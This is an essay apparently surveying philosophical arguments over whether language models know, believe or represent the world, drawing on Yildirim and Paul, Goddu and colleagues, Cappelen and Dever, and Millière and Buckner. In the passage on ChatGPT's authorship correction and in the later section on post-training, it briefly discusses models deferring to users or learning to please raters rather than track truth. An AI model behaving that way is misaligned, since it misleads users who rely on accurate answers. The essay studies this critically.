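Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, accept that language models have knowledge, but of a new kind that they call instrumental knowledge.

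They contrast it with "worldly" knowledge, the ordinary kind, which relies on a world model. A world model is a mental representation that preserves the structure of what it represents, as a street map preserves which roads meet. People know that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball because they can work out in their heads how the objects would move.

Instrumental knowledge consists of abilities. A model has it if it can do a wide range of tasks that people set in ordinary language, and its answers are relevant and often approximately true. Yildirim and Paul suggest that models acquire these abilities because web pages implicitly contain many tasks. For example, "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read", often introduces a summary. A model that recognises this will predict the next words better, so training pushes a model to infer what task a text poses and adjust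 its calculations to suit.

Using language well takes more than knowing grammar, but it may not require understanding the physical world. A program might translate French into English very well by learning how phrases in the two languages correspond, even if nothing in it represented the physical things those phrases describe.

In January 2026 Paul set out three conditions for instrumental knowledge: the proposition must be true, the model must have an "instrumental belief" in it, and the model must have produced the answer reliably. This account is close to reliabilism but requires a less demanding kind of belief.

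Because of the first condition, each hallucination counts only against the model's knowledge of that particular fact. A small model that names Sydney as Australia's capital doesn't express knowledge, but it may still know the capital of France, just as a person who misremembers one date can know many others. On this account, DeepSeek-V3 didn't know Adam Kalai's birthday, and wouldn't have known it even if one of its three guesses had been right, because it produced them unreliably. The account therefore still needs a way to determine which answers come from the same process, which is the generality problem again.

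A thermostat is reliable too, but it doesn't have instrumental knowledge, because it does one job and never has to work out what someone is asking for. That seems right, but it's odd that requiring a wide range of tasks would also deny instrumental knowledge to AlphaFold 2, which only predicts the shapes of proteins, while a mediocre chatbot would have plenty.

Yildirim and Paul illustrate the difference between the two kinds of knowledge with a small test. They asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it answered correctly every time. Then they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube". The physics hadn't changed, but GPT-4 wrongly answered eight times out of ten that balancing a cube on a sphere is easier. Yildirim and Paul suggest that the model may have been comparing how plausible the phrases were, which works well for common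 wording but badly for rare wording.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and two questions make a very small test, but the result still raises a problem for the definition. "A ball on a box" and "a sphere on a cube" describe much the same arrangement, so GPT-4 apparently had instrumental knowledge of a fact that it denied when the wording changed. Perhaps instrumental knowledge is knowledge of which sentences to produce. Then it isn't quite propositional knowledge, which is knowledge of a fact however it is worded. Or perhaps GPT-4 didn't know the fact, and ten right answers out of ten weren't enough to show that it did.

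### Can prediction teach a model about causes?

Yildirim and Paul concede that it takes "a leap of faith" to suppose that models form world models by predicting text. Their best evidence that this can happen comes from a study of Othello, a board game in which players capture their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on more than a million transcripts of games made up of random legal moves. The transcripts listed the moves but didn't show the board.

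The model learned to predict legal moves, and a probe could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. When Li and colleagues altered the activations to change the colour of a disc, the model's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board. So the model had formed something like an internal picture of the board and used it to predict moves.

Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024) argue in *LLMs don't know anything*, a published reply to Yildirim and Paul, that prediction can never amount to a grasp of causes. They ask the reader to imagine coloured lights on a wall that repeatedly go green, yellow, red. Anyone can predict that green comes after red without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing the pattern, or what would stop it. In their view, no number of observations can teach an observer what it is for one thing to *make* another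 happen. Humans develop this idea from their own and other people's goal-directed actions.

They also object to the name "instrumental knowledge" because psychologists already use it for what an animal learns from the results of its own actions, as when a rat finds out that pressing a lever brings food. They see no similarity between this kind of learning and guessing the next word.

The Othello model is awkward for Goddu and colleagues because it had only ever predicted moves, yet it responded correctly when a disc changed colour. Grasping causes partly means working out what would follow if things were different. However, in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the debate, Millière and Buckner (2026) report that later researchers found a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflicted, rather than a single consistent model of the board. There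 is also no evidence that the model tried out future moves to find a winning one.

Othello is also far simpler than the world. It has 64 squares, each with its own token, and the researchers could generate as many games as they liked. Evidence from ordinary text is weaker. One study compared how similar pairs of colours look to people with how similar a language model's representations of their names were. The correlation was roughly 0.2, which accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation. Yildirim and Paul expected better models to do better, but they note that colour is an easy case because people write about it a lot and its structure is simple.

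Text differs from lights on a wall because people use it to record what they did and what happened next. A model's training text therefore includes repair manuals, laboratory reports and complaints about recipes that went wrong. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer have never run an experiment on it either, but read it or heard it from somebody.

Goddu and colleagues could answer that such readers understood what they read because they already had the idea of a cause, which they got by knocking things over as toddlers. So the disagreement is about whether a system could acquire the idea from other people's accounts of acting, or only by acting. The evidence Goddu and colleagues cite is about how children develop, and it doesn't rule out other ways of acquiring the idea.

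### Do agents change the argument?

The other argument in Goddu and colleagues' letter is that language models are tools. A map doesn't know the way home, although people need knowledge to draw and use one. They argue that language models, like maps and abacuses, perform people's tasks and have none of their own, and that their answers are true or relevant only by human standards. They call ChatGPT "a pretend subject", built by real people to seem like a real one, and argue that improving a model of something doesn't turn it into the thing it models.

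They also say that models don't really do anything. That claim was easier to make when a program only received a question and returned text. Developers now connect models to tools and run them in a loop, so the model receives the results of each action before it chooses the next.

Suppose an agent of this kind has to repair a program that prints the wrong date. It changes a line that deals with time zones, runs the program again and gets the right date. When it puts the old line back, the error returns. The agent has learned by experiment that this line makes the difference. Goddu and colleagues argue that prediction can't supply this "difference-making" knowledge. The knowledge also comes from the results of the agent's own actions, as their definition of instrumental knowledge requires.

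Training has changed in the same direction. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, which is much more like a rat learning to press a lever than like watching lights on a wall.

Whether this makes the system an agent in the philosophical sense depends on the definition. Millière and Buckner describe Butlin's account, on which an agent is a system that can learn to choose actions because they help achieve a goal over several steps. They think many systems built around language models arguably qualify. But most of these systems get their goals from their designers and never develop a coherent set of their own, so on Butlin's account they don't have desires in the way people do.

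Dung treats agency as a matter of degree. Language models pursue goals reasonably well, but they have little autonomy, because they wait for a prompt, and little efficacy, because they can't act physically. This makes them more like passive tools than actors. The description fits a chatbot better than an agent that works for hours on one instruction and changes real files.

Goddu and colleagues could still insist that the date matters to the user and not to the agent. That is plausible, but it is unclear why it should prevent the agent from knowing which line was at fault. Knowledge is usually thought to require truth, belief and justification, and none of these obviously requires the knower to care. Zagzebski does require good motives, but hers is a minority view. Goddu and colleagues would need to show that only something with needs of its own can have beliefs. They assert that knowing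 is linked to living as a social, biological organism, but they have little room to argue for this in a two-page letter.

The example of the agent also offers only limited support, because any knowledge the agent has of the program comes from running it. When the same model writes "Canberra" from its parameters, it hasn't tested anything. On Goddu and colleagues' view, its skill at debugging doesn't make that answer knowledge. On Shanahan's view it might, because the ability to check and revise is what makes it reasonable to speak of beliefs at all.

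### From answering a question to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever defend the boldest position, which they call the Whole Hog Thesis. They hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans, and that it can know, believe, want, plan and act. They leave aside whether it is conscious.

Their argument begins with an observation that anyone can make. If someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and correctly answers that it is Paris. They then add a series of links between mental capacities, including these:

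1. Anything that can be relied on to answer many different questions about a subject correctly knows something about it.
2. Anything that knows things also believes them.
3. Anything that answers questions performs actions.
4. Anything that performs actions has intentions, and therefore goals.

Anyone who accepts the observation and the links must also accept that ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals. Cappelen and Dever deliberately avoid starting from a theory of the mind or the calculations inside the model. People don't examine their friends' neurons to find out whether they know that Paris is the capital of France, and Cappelen and Dever see no reason to treat ChatGPT differently.

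An obvious objection is that people observe only text on a screen, and that "understands" and "answers" are already interpretations of it. Fluent text has misled people before. People attributed intelligence even to Eliza, a very basic chatbot from the 1960s, and Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues warn against assuming that whatever is good at language must be good at thought. Cappelen and Dever could reply that Eliza would fail the first link, because it couldn't reliably answer questions about France or anything else. That reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend on the reliability of the answers rather than on the plain observation.

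Critics of reliabilism deny the first link, from reliable answers to knowledge. Truetemp reliably gives the right temperature, but many philosophers think he doesn't know it. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a more extreme case, a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a gigantic database of possible exchanges. It would answer any question about France, but few people would say it knew anything. Millière and Buckner point out that language models differ from this machine because they can memorise only a limited amount and they produce sentences that weren't in their training text.

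Cappelen and Dever allow exceptions to the links. They treat an action as strong evidence of an intention, but stronger evidence could outweigh it. They could therefore say that Block's machine seems to know things until somebody opens it and finds the database. But they also say that their conclusions don't depend on how ChatGPT works inside, which is hard to reconcile with that reply. If finding a database inside a machine would show that it had no knowledge, then what researchers find inside ChatGPT matters too, including the uneven results from truth probes.

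Goddu and colleagues could accept every one of these links and argue in the opposite direction: if models have no goals, they have no intentions, so they perform no actions and don't really answer questions. Which way to argue depends on whether we are more certain that ChatGPT answers questions or that it has no goals of its own. Cappelen and Dever trust the observation that it answers questions more than any theory about goals, and they deny that people are speaking loosely or pretending when they say that ChatGPT answered them. Shanahan thinks that a good deal of such talk is loose.

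One can reject the sceptics' position without attributing a full mental life to models. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two common strategies for debunking claims that models have mental states, one of which appeals to how models came to behave as they do. It concludes that neither is decisive, mainly because both rely on the conclusion they are meant to establish. It also suggests that the natural starting point may be a modest view on which models have some mental states. On such a view, a model might have beliefs about Australia without wanting or planning anything.

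### Do hallucinations show that there is no knower?

Sceptics often cite hallucinations as proof that language models have no minds. Cappelen and Dever call this inference from poor performance to the absence of a mind the performance–existence fallacy. They reply that humans show all the hallucinations and other strange errors that language models do, and more. Children make things up, give irrelevant answers and burst into tears because an imaginary friend told them to, yet everyone still credits them with thoughts and plans. Aliens with perfect memories would make the same mistake as the sceptics if they concluded that humans are mindless because humans can't remember what happened 742 days ago.

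*Going Whole Hog* is right that a language model's errors don't show that it lacks a mind. But having a mind isn't enough for knowing a particular fact. A child who says that seven times eight is 54 has a mind but doesn't know the answer. Even if the paper's whole argument succeeds, a model's answer that Australia's capital is Sydney is still not knowledge.

Errors can also show that a model's earlier successes were less impressive than they looked. Millière and Buckner distinguish performance on a task from the competence supposed to explain it. Models that could solve advanced mathematics problems have failed on variations of the trick question about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. If a model gets the usual version right only because it has seen it many times, its answer was never good evidence that it understood weight.

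*Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026) reports a similar test with a new version of the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors. A panel of models and a panel of people responded very differently. The paper attributes some failures to "overshadowing", in which the usual discussion of a puzzle is so dominant that models miss a small change that makes the usual answer absurd. If the doors were glass, for instance, the contestant could see the prize, and recommending a switch would be pointless. The paper concludes that the intelligence is in the humans, not the models. It also predicts that models will soon respond to the new puzzle as people do, because people will have written about it.

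People make similar mistakes. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable, and Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which language models did the same. So a few failures on altered puzzles don't distinguish models from humans as clearly as the paper's conclusion suggests. Those failures are also more relevant to puzzles that someone has to work out than to remembered facts such as capitals.

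In one of Cappelen and Dever's examples, ChatGPT says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference*, the user replies that it was Gareth Evans, and ChatGPT thanks the user and corrects itself. This looks like someone changing their mind in response to evidence, but because the user was right, ChatGPT may have simply agreed with the user. A harder test is whether ChatGPT would have agreed just as readily that Bertrand Russell wrote the book. If so, it was following the user rather than the evidence.

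### Does a model have reasons for what it writes?

Another common objection is that even if models have beliefs, they can't know anything because they have no justification for them. Cappelen and Dever reply that models do have evidence that justifies their beliefs. This reply is most convincing when a user supplies a document or the model has just read search results. When a model answers from its parameters, the only evidence it could have is its training text, which it can no longer consult. But people can be justified in believing a fact after forgetting where they learned it, as Goldman argued.

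Whether a language model can be a knower depends largely on what justification is for. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2025) combines internalist and externalist ideas in a theory of how justification is spread across groups of people. The theory distinguishes reliably passing on truths from being able to reflect on the reasons for them. A model could do the first without the second. Most people who say that Canberra is the capital of Australia don't reflect on their reasons either, but most could give some sort of reason if pressed and would notice if it was a bad one.

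Stoljar and Zhang, whose argument Millière and Buckner summarise, think that a model's evidence is about words rather than the things they refer to. Training gives a model information about the word "bananas", such as which words tend to appear near it, but nothing about the fruit follows from that alone. A model that drew conclusions about bananas from premises about word frequencies would be reasoning so badly that it wouldn't count as thinking about bananas, but at most about words.

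The argument is weaker if something inside the model represents bananas or Australia, and not just the words for them. According to Millière and Buckner, most theories say that a representation must carry information about the thing it represents, and that the system must use that information. It must also be possible for the representation to be wrong. If a frog has a nerve cell that responds to flies and occasionally to bees, one could say that the cell correctly detects "flies or bees". Its response to a bee counts as a mistake only if the cell has the function of detecting flies, which in a frog comes from evolution.

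Pretraining seems to give a model's internal states only the function of predicting words. If that is their only function, a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital has at worst produced an unlikely word. Mollo and Millière argue that post-training can give these states a further function. If people prefer accurate answers, training keeps the states that help the model get facts right. Tracking facts then becomes part of those states' function, so naming Sydney as the capital counts as a mistake about Australia.

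This reply depends on the quality of the feedback. Raters who can't check an answer reward whatever sounds right, as DeVilling complains, and a model trained on their preferences alone might have states whose function is to please them. Training against checked answers, or against programs that either run or crash, is better grounds for saying that a model's states are about the world. On this account, cameras and robot bodies matter less than many critics suppose, because the test is whether training selected for accuracy about the world.

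Even if a language model has internal states that represent the world, those states might not be beliefs. Millière and Buckner report that Goldstein and Levinstein see good evidence for such representations but doubt that they are stable enough to count as beliefs, since a model's answers change with the wording of a question. Chalmers suggests looking for "generalized propositional attitudes", states that resemble beliefs and desires but needn't share every feature of human ones. A researcher could then ask whether a model treats "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true, and how firmly, without first deciding whether it has a mind. The researcher would still need a good way to measure this. Keeling and Street argue that the three usual methods are all unreliable: asking the model how confident it is, counting how often it repeats an answer, and reading the probabilities of its tokens.
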